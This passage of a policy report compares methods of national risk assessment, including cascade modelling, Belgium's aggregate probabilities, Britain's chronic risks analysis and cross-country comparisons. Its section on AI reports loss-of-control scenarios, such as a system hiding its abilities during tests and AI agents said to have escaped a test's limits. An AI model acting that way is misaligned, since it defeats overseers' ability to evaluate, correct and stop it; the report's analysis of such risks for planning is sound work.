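| Water | 0% | 11.9% |

Unlike a Bayesian network, the model handles loops easily. It also covers a whole economy with data that most governments already have.

Edward Oughton and colleagues (2017) used input-output modelling in *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather due to failure in electricity transmission infrastructure*. They estimated that a solar storm that cut off power to two-thirds of the American population would cost the country $41.5 billion a day, and other countries a further $7 billion through supply chains. Across the blackout areas they considered, the direct cost of losing electricity was on average only 49 per cent of the total. A government that compared only the direct cost with the price of protecting transformers might therefore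 protect too few of them.

The model has two serious faults as a guide to emergencies. It treats harm as proportional to the loss, so losing 2 per cent of the electricity supply does a tenth of the harm of losing 20 per cent. In practice, a grid may absorb a small loss without anyone noticing and collapse after a large one. The tables also measure dependence by spending. A hospital might spend less than 1 per cent of its budget on water, but it can't stay open for long without it. Input-output models are therefore better for estimating what a long disruption would cost than for predicting which services would stop.

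### Simulating infrastructure

In a network simulation, analysts map the actual substations, pumping stations and phone masts and record which ones supply which. They add a hazard, such as a flood of a given depth, and use damage curves to decide which equipment fails. The computer then switches off everything that depends on the failed equipment, then everything that depends on that, and continues until nothing more fails. Analysts count the people who have lost each service and repeat the process for other floods.

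MIRACA, a European research project, provides a worked example of the first part of this process for river floods and Belgium's roads. Users extract the road data, obtain flood maps, and apply curves that relate water depth to damage. They can then calculate the risk for the whole country. Analysing the road system also means finding out which journeys become impossible, because a cheap bridge may be the only way to reach a hospital.

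Linked networks can be more fragile than separate ones. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), after a 2003 blackout in Italy in which power and communications failures made each other worse. In their model, each point in a random network needs one partner in the other network to work. If points have k connections on average, a single network breaks up when the share of working points drops below 1/k, while a linked pair breaks up at about 2.46/k. With four connections per point, a single network can lose 75 per cent of its points before it breaks up, but a linked pair can lose only 39 per cent.

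These percentages don't apply to any actual country, because real networks are not random and backup batteries make them less dependent on each other. But a safety margin calculated for the power grid alone may still be too small if the grid and the telephone network depend on each other.

The main obstacle to simulating networks is a lack of information. Companies often keep their network maps secret, for good reasons, and may not know which of their customers are critical. In Texas, most of the gas facilities were missing from the electricity companies' lists of critical customers, so even an excellent simulation using those lists would have shown the gas still flowing. Network simulation is worth the expense for electricity, telecommunications and water, where one failure can affect millions of people, but it is much less suited to representing a loss of trust or a strike.

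### Storylines and stress tests

A storyline follows one plausible sequence of events in detail without giving it a probability. In a stress test, officials or companies then work out whether they could cope with those events. This approach suits interactions that nobody can reliably quantify, including a second disaster that strikes during recovery from the first.

In 2011 the United States Geological Survey published the ARkStorm scenario, a severe winter storm in California. Scientists built it by joining two real storms, from January 1969 and February 1986, as if one had directly followed the other. Engineers and economists then estimated the floods, landslides and damage to roads, power and water. They put the total loss at about $725 billion and expected 1.5 million people to need evacuation. Because both storms had really happened, the weather was hard to dismiss as impossible, although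 the combination was new.

*Klimaatdreigingen, bijbehorende cascade-effecten en gevolgen voor crisisrespons* (2026), from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, combines a review of earlier research with a smaller exercise, in which participants worked through a scenario of long drought, extreme heat and a wildfire. The organisers used dilemmas to reveal bottlenecks, concentrating on what emergency services would run short of. In such a summer, firefighters might want water that a drinking water company was trying to save. People who have to share the water notice this conflict quickly, but a Bayesian network would be unlikely to reveal it unless someone had already thought of it. NIPV concluded that climate threats bring new kinds of complexity to emergency response.

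Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because people tend to find them more believable than vague ones, even though every added detail makes a scenario less likely. And each stress test covers only one sequence of events, so a country that passes a test of a drought followed by a fire may still be unprepared for a flood followed by an epidemic.

### Belgium's aggregate probabilities

Most of these methods come from research outside national risk assessments. Few governments calculate interactions inside their assessments, but Belgium does. The European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025) describes the Belgian approach as unusually detailed and mentions a "specific method for assessing aggregate probability for cascading risks", introduced since 2020.

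Belgium's National Crisis Centre (NCCN) previously used a simpler process, according to its *Belgian National Risk Assessment*. In that process, 100 experts from 40 public organisations estimated the likelihood and impact of scenarios over five years, in four steps that did not include cascades. For the 2023–2026 assessment, the NCCN involved more than 160 experts from almost 140 organisations and examined 118 risks. Specialists assessed the risks in their own subjects and also considered which risks cause which others.

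The method separates a risk's direct likelihood from its total likelihood. The direct likelihood is the chance that the risk occurs without another risk on the list causing it. The total likelihood also includes the times when another risk causes it. For heatwaves and droughts the two are the same, because the experts found no other risk that causes them. Lightning and various accidents can cause wildfires, but they add very little to the total likelihood. By contrast, a failure of digital infrastructure is the most important cause of a long disruption of air traffic, because control towers need it to communicate with aircraft.

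A standard formula shows how such estimates fit together, though the Belgian calculation may differ in its details. If D is the direct likelihood, T₁, T₂ and so on are the total likelihoods of the causes, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the chances that each cause leads to the risk, then

Total likelihood = 1 − (1 − D)(1 − T₁c₁)(1 − T₂c₂)…

Suppose air traffic has a 1 per cent direct chance of a long disruption within three years. A serious digital failure has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would disrupt air traffic in one case out of five. A failure of satellite services has a 2 per cent chance and would disrupt air traffic in one case out of four. The total likelihood of disruption is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995, or 3.5 per cent. Aviation experts who left out the other two risks would have reported 1 per cent, less than a third of the total.

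The assessment likewise divides impact into direct impact, the harm a risk does itself, and indirect impact, the harm from the risks it sets off. For wildfires, the indirect impact matters more. Invasive plants and animals move into the bare ground a fire leaves, and they do more damage than anything else in the cascade. Few people asked to assess a forest fire would think of this, so it shows what experts can gain by looking at links between disciplines.

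Expected losses that include indirect impacts are suitable for comparing risks but not for adding them together, because the same loss can be counted twice. Suppose wildfires have a 50 per cent chance of occurring and do €20 million of direct damage, and that 30 per cent of them lead to an invasion costing €100 million. The expected loss from wildfires, including the invasions they cause, is 0.5 × (20 + 30), or €25 million. If invasions also have a direct likelihood of 10 per cent, their total likelihood is 23.5 per cent and their expected loss is €23.5 million. Adding the two losses gives €48.5 million, but the true total is €33.5 million, because the invasions that follow fires are counted under both risks.

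The NCCN also used the links to estimate the effects of climate change in 2050–2053. It kept each scenario and its impact the same, and asked experts how the direct likelihood would change. Any increase also raised the likelihood of the risks that the scenario could trigger. For example, the experts expected old dykes to fail more often as the sea rises, causing more coastal floods. They also expected more international armed conflicts, and therefore more people seeking protection in Belgium. Keeping the impact fixed makes the calculation manageable, though a heatwave in 2050 could do more harm than the same heatwave today if the population is older.

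The NCCN did not study compound risks, which it defines as independent risks that happen at the same time. It also did not study "polycrises", in which several crises develop together and strengthen each other. The assessment therefore does not cover a disaster that strikes during recovery from another. Its analysis of a national blackout partly accounts for trouble in neighbouring countries by assuming that Belgium can import little or no electricity, but it does not treat that trouble as a risk with its own likelihood.

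When one risk is linked to another, the first scenario also has to be severe enough to cause the second. The digital failure that the report describes in detail lasts less than an hour and affects one provider, while the aviation scenario involves more than ten days without normal service. Such a short failure would not normally cause such a long disruption, so the link makes sense only if the experts had a much more serious digital failure in mind.

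The estimates come from experts, whose judgement is influenced by recent events. The NCCN acknowledges that the floods of 2021 undoubtedly affected how its experts judged flooding. If they overestimated floods, the links would also raise the estimates for every risk that floods can cause. The NCCN's public report covers 29 of the 118 risks and describes links, such as that from fires to invasive species, in words rather than numbers, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Even so, a rough estimate of a link is usually better than leaving the link out, which treats it as zero.

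Latvia adopted Belgium's framework for cascades but not Belgium's calculation. Many other European governments consider cascades in at least one scenario, usually by describing them in words.

### Too many combinations

The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of risks. A pandemic may affect the power supply differently from how a power failure affects a pandemic, so experts would have to consider each of the 3,741 pairs of British risks in both directions, a total of 7,482 links. A panel that spent five minutes on each of the 105,995 groups of three risks would need about 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

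Including different severities multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate. Twelve of Belgium's 118 risks are emerging ones, such as quantum computing, most of which it assesses only in words. The other 106 have 11,130 possible links between them. With three scenarios of different severity for each risk, every link needs nine probabilities, one for each combination of the cause's severity and the effect's. The total is about 100,000 probabilities, and there are data for hardly any of them.

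Analysts therefore reduce the number of interactions they study. Experts can first strike out links for which nobody can think of a mechanism, such as an effect of a cyberattack on earthquakes. Judging by Gill and Malamud's 90 interactions out of 441, this removes most of the matrix with little effort. Analysts may then drop weak links, or concentrate on the few services that most others need. Krīzes vadības centrs names electricity, digital infrastructure and satellite navigation as Latvia's critical dependencies. Others study only a handful of combinations. Montenegro has 51 single-risk scenarios, which form 1,275 pairs, but only eight scenarios that combine several risks, according to the European Commission.

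Bayesian networks need a further simplification. If ten risks can each cause a power failure, a complete probability table has a row for each of their 1,024 combinations. Analysts usually assume that the causes act separately and ask for only one probability per cause, as in the formula for total likelihood. This assumption is reasonable for ten ways to break a power line, but it rules out causes that are dangerous only in combination.

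Dropping weak links from a model can leave out a large part of a risk. Suppose 20 different risks each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and each would cause a national blackout in 2 per cent of cases. Each link adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a blackout, but together they add almost 2, which is twice the total chance of a power failure in the earlier network. A better rule is to drop links only after checking their combined contribution to each risk.

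Looking only at pairs can also hide a danger. A town might have three sources of drinking water, any one of which is enough. Losing two does no harm, so an expert who checked every pair would find no problem. If each source independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing in an ordinary year, all three fail together once in 1,000 years on average. In a drought that raises each chance to 50 per cent, the town has a 12.5 per cent chance of running out of water.

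No rule for removing links can protect against mechanisms that nobody has imagined. It helps to ask people from outside the subject and to work backwards from a failure. For example, analysts can start with a closed hospital and ask what could have closed it, rather than list everything a storm could do. They then only have to trace a few dozen essential services, and they may find causes that no risk owner had suggested.

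### Which methods suit a whole country?

No single method can cover a national risk register in detail. An interaction matrix can cover the whole list, and a government could complete a simple one in a few workshops. Belgium's approach goes further by changing the likelihoods and impacts that ministers see. It is the best model for other countries to copy, as long as they publish the most important links, give ranges for them and check that the scenarios at both ends of each link match.

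The more detailed methods are worth using where a mistake would have serious consequences. Copulas are suited to coastal flood planning, where the necessary data exist. Network simulations and Bayesian networks are most useful for electricity and the services that depend on it, because so many cascades involve a power failure. Input-output models can then estimate the economic cost of a long power failure. Storylines are probably the best choice for a disaster that strikes during recovery from another, because the outcome depends on tired staff, depleted supplies and political decisions, which experts can discuss more easily than quantify.

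Governments could also do more to check the probabilities they already use. Every large power cut shows how long phone masts kept working, how many pumping stations stopped and which hospitals ran short of fuel. If officials wrote down their estimates beforehand and recorded what happened, even in regional power cuts abroad, they could replace some of the guesses in a network like the one above with measurements. A single power cut could provide evidence about its effects from hundreds of separate sites, although it would provide little about how often power cuts happen.

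## How are slow and unprecedented risks assessed?

Officials can describe a power cut as a scenario and estimate its chance of happening within five years, because it has a beginning and an end and they can count the people it affects. This method doesn't work for climate change, which is already happening and has no end date. It also works poorly for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the technology changes within months and the worst things it might do have never happened.

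The UK government assesses chronic risks separately from acute risks such as floods and terrorist attacks. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life. They include climate change, AI and antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them.

### Why a five-year scenario doesn't fit

Suppose infections that drugs no longer cure kill 300 people a year. On the British matrix they would score 5 for likelihood, because they are certain to happen. They would also score 5 for impact, because they would kill 1,500 people in five years and the top class starts just above 1,000. They would rank above a pandemic, in a corner of the matrix that is empty in the 2026 register. But an emergency plan would not help, because the deaths would be spread over many hospitals and years. If officials counted only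 one year's deaths, the impact score would fall to 4. The score for a slow problem therefore depends on how many years of harm officials choose to count, a choice they don't face with a flood, which ends by itself.

Scores can also hide slow change. Suppose climate change doubles the yearly chance of a particular flood from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent over 30 years. Its chance of happening within five years rises from 2.0 to 3.9 per cent, but both figures score 3, so the registers from those 30 years would show no change in its likelihood score.

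Advanced AI is hard to assess for a different reason. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could do sudden harm, so officials could write a scenario with a start and an end. But their estimate of the scenario's likelihood might be out of date before the next edition of the register.

### The House of Lords report of 2021

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British officials assessed every national risk over a two-year period. The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) concluded that the national assessment failed to account for chronic risks and was biased against unlikely disasters with very large impacts. The report followed a year-long inquiry during the pandemic, in which a committee questioned 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the assessment.

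Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, defended the two-year period by saying that officials become less certain over longer periods about how a risk will develop. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Hargreaves was right about the uncertainty, but a short period only leaves out the years that are hardest to predict, and for climate change those are also likely to be the most harmful.

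Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, thought officials should also assess the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how quickly it can go from unlikely to likely. Officials would have to update their assessments of fast-changing risks more often, because a longer assessment period alone would not address velocity.

The committee wanted the main assessment to cover five years, with yearly updates and more frequent ones for fast-changing risks. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, unlikely risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity, likewise called for a period well beyond two years.

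The committee also proposed grouping risks by how governments need to manage them, using classes that the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn had named after Greek myths. The "Cassandra" class covers likely, very harmful risks whose damage comes long after the cause, so people worry too little about them. Renn's example is climate change. "Pandora's box" covers risks whose likelihood and impact are uncertain and whose damage would be widespread, lasting and irreversible, such as some organic pollutants. A matrix does not show delay or irreversibility. Renn told the committee that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of this system.

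In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed to assess some risks over periods of up to five years, but kept the period for attacks at two years, saying that the uncertainty beyond that was unacceptably high. They promised to consider Renn's classes but did not adopt the 15-year assessment. Officials would instead assess chronic risks separately, using a method designed for them. The result appeared more than three years later.

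### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science prepared together, came out on 8 July 2025. It lists 26 risks in seven themes:

| Theme | Chronic risks |
|---|---|
| Security | terrorism; organised crime; fraud and illicit finance |
| Technology and cyber security | cyber threats; end-to-end encryption; reliance on digital platforms; dominance of global technology companies; AI |
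| Geopolitical | challenges to international institutions; threats from other states |
| Environmental | climate change; biodiversity loss; competition for critical minerals; pollution |
| Societal | demographic change; disproportionate harm to vulnerable people; disinformation and misinformation |
| Biosecurity | antimicrobial resistance; animal diseases; foodborne diseases; plant pests; engineering biology; collection of human biological data |
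| Economic | reliance on global supply chains; new financial systems; skills shortages |

Officials chose the risks by consulting experts inside and outside government. They stated no threshold for inclusion, so it is hard to tell why foodborne diseases are on the list and public debt is not. They assessed 25 of the 26 risks. The other, end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, was still "under review".

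The government gives none of the risks a likelihood score because it considers estimates of probability and impact less effective for lasting problems that affect whole systems. Officials instead reviewed the research on each risk and asked other departments and academics to challenge their account. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to describe what might happen next, separating short-term trends from longer-term uncertainties. Each assessment also lists examples of vulnerabilities and countermeasures.

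The entry on global technology companies, for example, reports that two companies controlled 70–90 per cent of the British cloud computing market in 2023. In the short term, East Asian companies could challenge today's leaders. In the longer term, a few dominant companies might threaten to leave unless governments lowered taxes and relaxed regulation. The entry doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, or whether they would be worse than other risks, such as the loss of another ten per cent of the country's insects.

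The government suggests that organisations use the analysis in workshops. Participants pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that they rely less on their preconceptions. They write short scenarios in which the risks combine, trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead, and choose the three most important measures. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Companies try to hire more cyber security staff, but a skills shortage leaves many of them undefended.

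### How the analysis shows links

Each assessment includes a diagram that links the risk to other chronic and acute risks, with a short explanation of each link. A larger map shows whether one risk strengthens or weakens the effects of another. Officials counted these links to find the most connected risks. Challenges to international institutions directly affect the largest number of other risks, because countries need to cooperate on problems such as climate change and terrorism. Threats from other states have the most connections in total, including links to 11 acute risks.

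The government also uses the counts to choose what kind of policy a risk needs. The dominance of technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. Officials conclude that dealing with other risks would do little to reduce this dominance, so it needs measures of its own. By contrast, many chronic risks harm vulnerable people, so the government recommends dealing with the causes.

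This is sensible advice, but a count gives a weak link as much importance as a strong one. The count also depends on how finely officials divided the list. Biosecurity has six entries, while climate change has one. If officials had listed heat, drought and sea-level rise separately, anything that made climate change worse would have had three links instead of one. Departments can use the counts to decide whom to talk to, but not to work out which link does the most harm.

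### What the owners of acute risks must show

The UK government connects the two lists by requiring departments, whenever they update an acute risk, to give evidence of how chronic risks appear in it, interact with it and make it worse. The department responsible for floods, for instance, has to consider climate change.

This rule brings slow change into the main assessment, but only the part expected within the assessment period. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise this to 8 million by 2050. If the number rises steadily, it would grow by about 350,000, or 6 per cent, in the next five years and by 27 per cent by 2050. A department could follow the rule and report only the five-year increase, even though a flood wall built this year should still be standing in 2050.

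Small effects on many risks can also go unnoticed. Suppose ten kinds of attack each cause an average of £100 million of damage a year, and AI raises that cost by 10 per cent. Each department would add £10 million to its estimate, which is well within the usual margin of error. Together they would add £100 million a year, as much as an eleventh kind of attack, but the rule does not require anyone to calculate the total. No department's estimate would include harm that never causes an emergency, such as jobs lost to AI or deaths from untreatable infections after routine operations.

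### One list or two?

The Cabinet Office says it left chronic risks out of the register to make the register as usable as possible for emergency planners. This is a good reason, because a hospital can use a scenario for a power failure to decide how much fuel to store, but it can't do much with a score for biodiversity loss. Slow problems that are certain to continue would also fill the top of the matrix in every edition and draw attention away from disasters that need a plan.

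The main objection to separating the lists is that it may leave nobody in charge of chronic risks. The Cabinet Office gives every acute risk a lead department. The Chronic Risks Analysis has no such system, and the government warns that the countermeasures in it may not be current policy. Some chronic risks are still someone's responsibility. British law requires the government to assess the risks of climate change every five years, and the science department keeps a separate register of AI risks. A problem such as an ageing population is more likely to be neglected, because it affects nearly every department but isn't the main responsibility of any.

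Chronic risks also have no place in the ranking. A minister with money for either flood defences or new antibiotics can look up the score for floods, but there is no score for antimicrobial resistance. Officials could make a rough comparison without the matrix, by average deaths a year. A slow problem that kills 300 people a year does more harm on average than a disaster with a 2 per cent yearly chance of killing 5,000, which averages 100 deaths a year. The estimate for the slow problem would often be more reliable, because the deaths happen every year and doctors can count them.

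Keeping two lists therefore seems right, but the second would be more useful if it named an owner for each risk and included rough estimates of harm. For some entries, such as challenges to international institutions, any figure would be mostly a guess, and officials would do better to say so. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament.

### The American assessment of global catastrophes

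The United States has tried a longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to coordinate a risk assessment covering the next 30 years. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm human civilisation or set it back worldwide (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). An existential risk is one that could end in human extinction.

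Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried out the assessment at RAND, an American research organisation. It covers six hazards: nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and severe climate change, and AI. The pandemics include any caused by engineered pathogens.

According to UNDEF's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a summary on the website of Argentina's defence university, the researchers estimated likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", rather than forcing all six hazards onto one scale. For every hazard, they described the causes and uncertainties, considered whether the risk was likely to change over the next decade, and identified ways to reduce it. This is a reasonable compromise, because geologists can find traces of past supervolcanic eruptions in rocks, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.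 RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) found overall that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably continue to rise in the coming decade.

Assessing the rarest disasters over 30 years instead of five raises their likelihood scores only slightly. An eruption with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.05 per cent chance of happening within five years and a 0.3 per cent chance within 30, which would move it from the lowest score on the British scale to the second lowest. The Act's more important effect was to make officials consider such disasters, however unlikely.

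The American assessment leaves out most slow harm. It includes climate change only if it is sudden and severe, and antimicrobial resistance is not among its six hazards. It also assesses damage to civilisation as a whole, so a disaster that ruined one country might not qualify. It therefore can't replace a national assessment or an analysis like Britain's.

After the assessment, the Act calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy. Espinosa, Lathrop and colleagues summarized the findings and recommendations in a 12-page brief, but its recommendations do not bind any agency.

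### Where artificial intelligence appears

AI first appeared in the British register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. As of 2026, the government treats it as a chronic risk that also makes some acute risks worse. AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The Chronic Risks Analysis adds that criminals could use AI for fraud and that it might help someone design a biological weapon. The analysis also covers biased decisions and job losses, the latter of which could reduce tax revenue.

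The analysis does not cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include it. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including it, but said that the science department's AI Risk Register already contained loss-of-control scenarios. None of the new entries the government announced for the 2026 register is about loss of control. British officials therefore assess it as a scenario, but it is not on the public matrix, where people could compare it with a flood or a pandemic.

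The American government also assesses AI separately from its comparisons of ordinary disasters, as one of the six global hazards. Belgium includes emerging technologies such as quantum computing in its national assessment but describes most of its emerging risks in words. Officials in all three countries have been reluctant to score a new technology the way they score a flood.

Loss of control over AI is also hard to place on either British list. A House of Lords Library briefing describes two ways it could happen. People might gradually stop supervising AI systems because the decisions were too fast or complex to follow, or because they trusted the systems too much. That would be a chronic risk. Alternatively, a system might actively undermine human control, for example by hiding its abilities during tests, which could cause a sudden emergency.

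One argument for putting loss of control in the register is the possible scale of the harm. In the House of Lords debate *Superintelligent AI*, a member quoted the government's AI Security Institute as warning that the worst case could be "catastrophic" and "irreversible". A published scenario would also make departments agree on what they mean by loss of control. RAND Europe, which the government had commissioned to study the subject, recommended a shared definition, criteria for detecting an incident and procedures for containing it in July 2025.

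Recent events have strengthened this argument. The Library reported in January 2026 that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. In July, several AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the limits of a test. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a parliamentary committee asked the AI minister for an update. The escape shows how quickly an official summary of this risk can become outdated, although it was not a national emergency.

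The first argument against including loss of control over AI is that its likelihood is hard to estimate. Experts disagree about when it will become a significant risk, if it ever does, and forecasting tournaments have done little to settle such disagreements. An estimate of 0.1 to 10 per cent over five years would cover four of the five British likelihood scores. The assessment period is also hard to choose. Loss of control would usually be an accident, and Britain assesses accidents over five years. But it assesses attackers over only two years, and AI may be changing faster than they are.

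Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave the AI risk out of the register, which already includes a digital failure whose likelihood spans three of the five scores. A stronger objection is that the entry might not help anyone prepare, because AI companies and specialists would have to contain the AI system, and local planners already have scenarios for failures of power and computer networks.

The answer probably depends on the scenario. One that ended in human extinction would be useless to a local planner. In a more useful scenario, AI agents might spread through company networks for two weeks while their developer could not shut them down. Officials would then have to decide who could order a data centre to be switched off, and hospitals would have to find out which of their services would stop as a result.

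## How do countries' assessments differ?

Governments disagree about familiar dangers as well as about AI. Britain and Switzerland both rank a pandemic among their greatest risks, but they plan for outbreaks of different sizes and measure the harm in different units. Some differences between countries' assessments reflect real differences in risk. A landlocked country, for example, has no risk of coastal flooding. Many others come from the choice of method, and readers comparing published scores can easily confuse the two.

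### Six assessments compared

The table covers four European countries, the United States and Japan. The year is that of the edition.

| | UK (2026) | Switzerland (2025) | Netherlands (2022) | Norway (2019) | United States (2011) | Japan (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 87 risks, 8 linked scenarios | 44 hazards | about 60 scenarios | 25 scenarios | 23 events | 35 outcomes |
| Scenario rule | worst plausible version | "major", milder than "extreme" | plausible events that could disrupt society | severe but realistic events | events above a threshold of harm | outcomes that must never happen |
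| Time horizon | 5 years, or 2 for attacks | once in a given number of years | 5 years | long-run frequency | yearly frequency | none |
| Attacks | percentage chance | plausibility index | same likelihood classes, set by judgement | included as a separate group | expert estimates, kept secret | left out |
| Impact | most severe of seven dimensions | 12 indicators, in francs | scores for six vital interests | scores for five social values | six kinds of harm, compared separately | no common score |
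| Interactions | described in words | knock-on harm counted within each scenario | described in words | follow-on events traced for each scenario | events assessed separately | flow charts leading to each outcome |
| Published | register, but not the full assessment | method, scenarios and results | full report | full report | short summary | plan and assessment |

The number of entries is a poor measure of how thorough a government has been. Switzerland has eight entries for terrorism but only one for cyberattacks, which covers a campaign lasting several months against government and business. Its experts called individual cyberattacks "highly plausible" and the whole campaign only "somewhat plausible". Britain has separate entries for cyberattacks on different targets, so it has more entries for what may be much the same danger.

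Norway's civil protection directorate built up its assessment gradually, publishing several single scenarios after 2014, then combining them in 2019 and renaming the result an analysis of crisis scenarios (Pursiainen and Rød, 2021, *National disaster risk assessments in Europe*).

Japan's government starts by listing outcomes rather than events, such as mass deaths from a tsunami or a long loss of electricity. Ministries then check whether their programmes would prevent each one. This avoids arguments about which earthquake scenario to assess and focuses attention on what to fix. But the list covers only natural disasters, and because it doesn't score likelihood, officials can't use it to compare the risk of a tsunami with that of a volcanic eruption. Japanese seismologists publish earthquake probabilities separately, usually for the next 30 years.

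These choices can change which risk ranks first. In 2023, the public health researcher Nick Wilson and a co-author ranked six invented risks by expected deaths. They varied the severity of the scenario, the time horizon (one year or 50), and whether they counted future deaths in full or discounted them by 3 per cent a year. The ranking changed in seven of their eight analyses.

### The United States

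The American entry in the table dates from 2011, when the Department of Homeland Security produced the Strategic National Risk Assessment after President Obama ordered a national goal for preparedness. It compared nine natural events, four accidents and ten deliberate attacks. It counted earthquakes, floods and hurricanes only if they caused more than $100 million in direct damage.

Analysts estimated how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do in six categories, including deaths, direct economic costs and psychological distress. They kept the categories separate, much as the National Research Council had recommended a year earlier. The public summary gave general findings, such as that pandemics and cyberattacks were serious, but no scores, so outsiders couldn't tell which of the two the department considered worse.

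The government has since divided much of this work among separate assessments. FEMA's index covers natural hazards, and Van Abel and colleagues assessed global catastrophes. Neither assessment compares an ordinary hurricane with a cyberattack on the power grid.

In March 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which gave officials 240 days, until 13 November 2025, to develop a National Risk Register. The register was to quantify natural and malicious risks to the country's infrastructure, related systems and their users, and to guide federal budgets, intelligence work and investment by states and companies.

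This subject is narrower than Britain's, because a pandemic would count mainly for its effects on infrastructure. This use of the results is also more ambitious than Britain's, which is emergency planning. The order did not require publication, so officials could have met the deadline even if there is no public register.

### What gets onto the list

Switzerland's 44 hazards consist of 16 from nature, 14 technical failures and 14 from society, a group that includes pandemics, terrorism and war. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) charts the ten with the highest expected annual loss:

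1. pandemic
2. electricity shortage
3. earthquake
4. large numbers of people seeking protection
5. inland flooding
6. windstorm
7. drought
8. power outage
9. heatwave
10. rockfall

Electricity appears twice because a shortage and an outage are different scenarios. In the shortage, Switzerland lacks 30 per cent of its electricity for 12 weeks in winter. In the outage, several cantons lose all power for two to four days.

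The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis DES* gives a different top five, which includes power outages and drought but not earthquakes or floods. The two lists can't both rank the hazards by expected annual loss, so readers should check what a ranking measures before quoting it. The office also names armed conflict, pandemics and earthquakes as the three risks that could do the most damage. Armed conflict is missing from the chart because Switzerland doesn't assign probabilities to deliberate acts.

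Many countries leave war out of their national risk assessments. Lidén found that some assessments included military risks but that this was still the exception. Britain's register now has entries for conventional attacks on the British mainland, on a NATO ally and on a country outside the alliance.

Switzerland's national risk assessment had an entry for data centre outages in 2020 but dropped it in 2025. Britain, by contrast, added two entries for risks to data infrastructure in 2026, one for cyberattacks and one for other disruption. The UK government gives the second an impact score of 4, "significant", and a 5–25 per cent chance of happening within five years.

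Switzerland removed three entries in 2025, including one for attacks on dangerous goods travelling by rail. The Federal Office attributed the changes to its list to new findings and events, existing protective measures and technical developments. It kept separate entries for cyberattacks and for the loss of a mobile network, either of which could cause some of the same harm as a data centre failure. An entry can disappear because engineers have reduced the danger or because officials have decided to cover it elsewhere, so the missing data centre entry doesn't show that Swiss data centres are safer.

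Part of the difference over gas probably reflects a real difference in risk. In 2025, Switzerland added a gas shortage scenario to its assessment, with rationing for several weeks. In 2026, Britain removed its entry for disruption to Russian gas supplies, though it kept a general one for gas. Switzerland produces almost no gas and has no large stores of its own, while Britain has North Sea fields and terminals for importing gas by ship.

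Almost every country leaves out the largest disasters. Wilson and a co-author examined five national assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophes in them. Norway's had one sentence saying a large eruption could "cool the earth by several degrees", but did not cover how that would affect the world. Live Science's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* makes a similar complaint about Switzerland, whose scenarios include a moderate European eruption and a meteor about 20 metres across. The article also criticises Britain for ignoring nuclear war. That is now only partly fair, because the 2026 register has an entry for a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies.

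National officials have some reason to leave global famine out of their assessments, since no single country could prevent it. But they could still plan for a year in which no other country would sell them food.

### Nine countries, five shared risks

Kevin Kohler, a researcher at ETH Zurich, compared how nine European countries had rated five dangers that cross borders: an electricity shortage, a nuclear accident, a pandemic, severe space weather and a volcanic eruption. The countries have similar exposure to all five, so large gaps between their estimates need an explanation other than risk, such as differences in method. PreventionWeb's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* notes that Kohler also included estimates from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers.

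Countries' estimates of the likelihood of a severe nuclear accident differed by a factor of up to 10,000, and their estimates for a large volcanic eruption by up to 5,000, according to Kohler's abstract in the Center for Security Studies' *CSS Risk and Resilience Reports*. Kohler attributed some of this to method, including whether assessors used engineering models or counted past accidents, and which records they chose.

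A rough calculation shows how the nuclear gap can arise. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) and have had two accidents of the worst class, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 10,000 reactor-years. Suppose one assessor uses this record while another uses an engineering model that gives one such accident per million reactor-years:

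| | From past accidents | From the model |
|---|---|---|
| Four reactors at home | once in 2,500 years | once in 250,000 years |
| Four at home and 100 in neighbouring countries | once in 96 years | once in 9,600 years |

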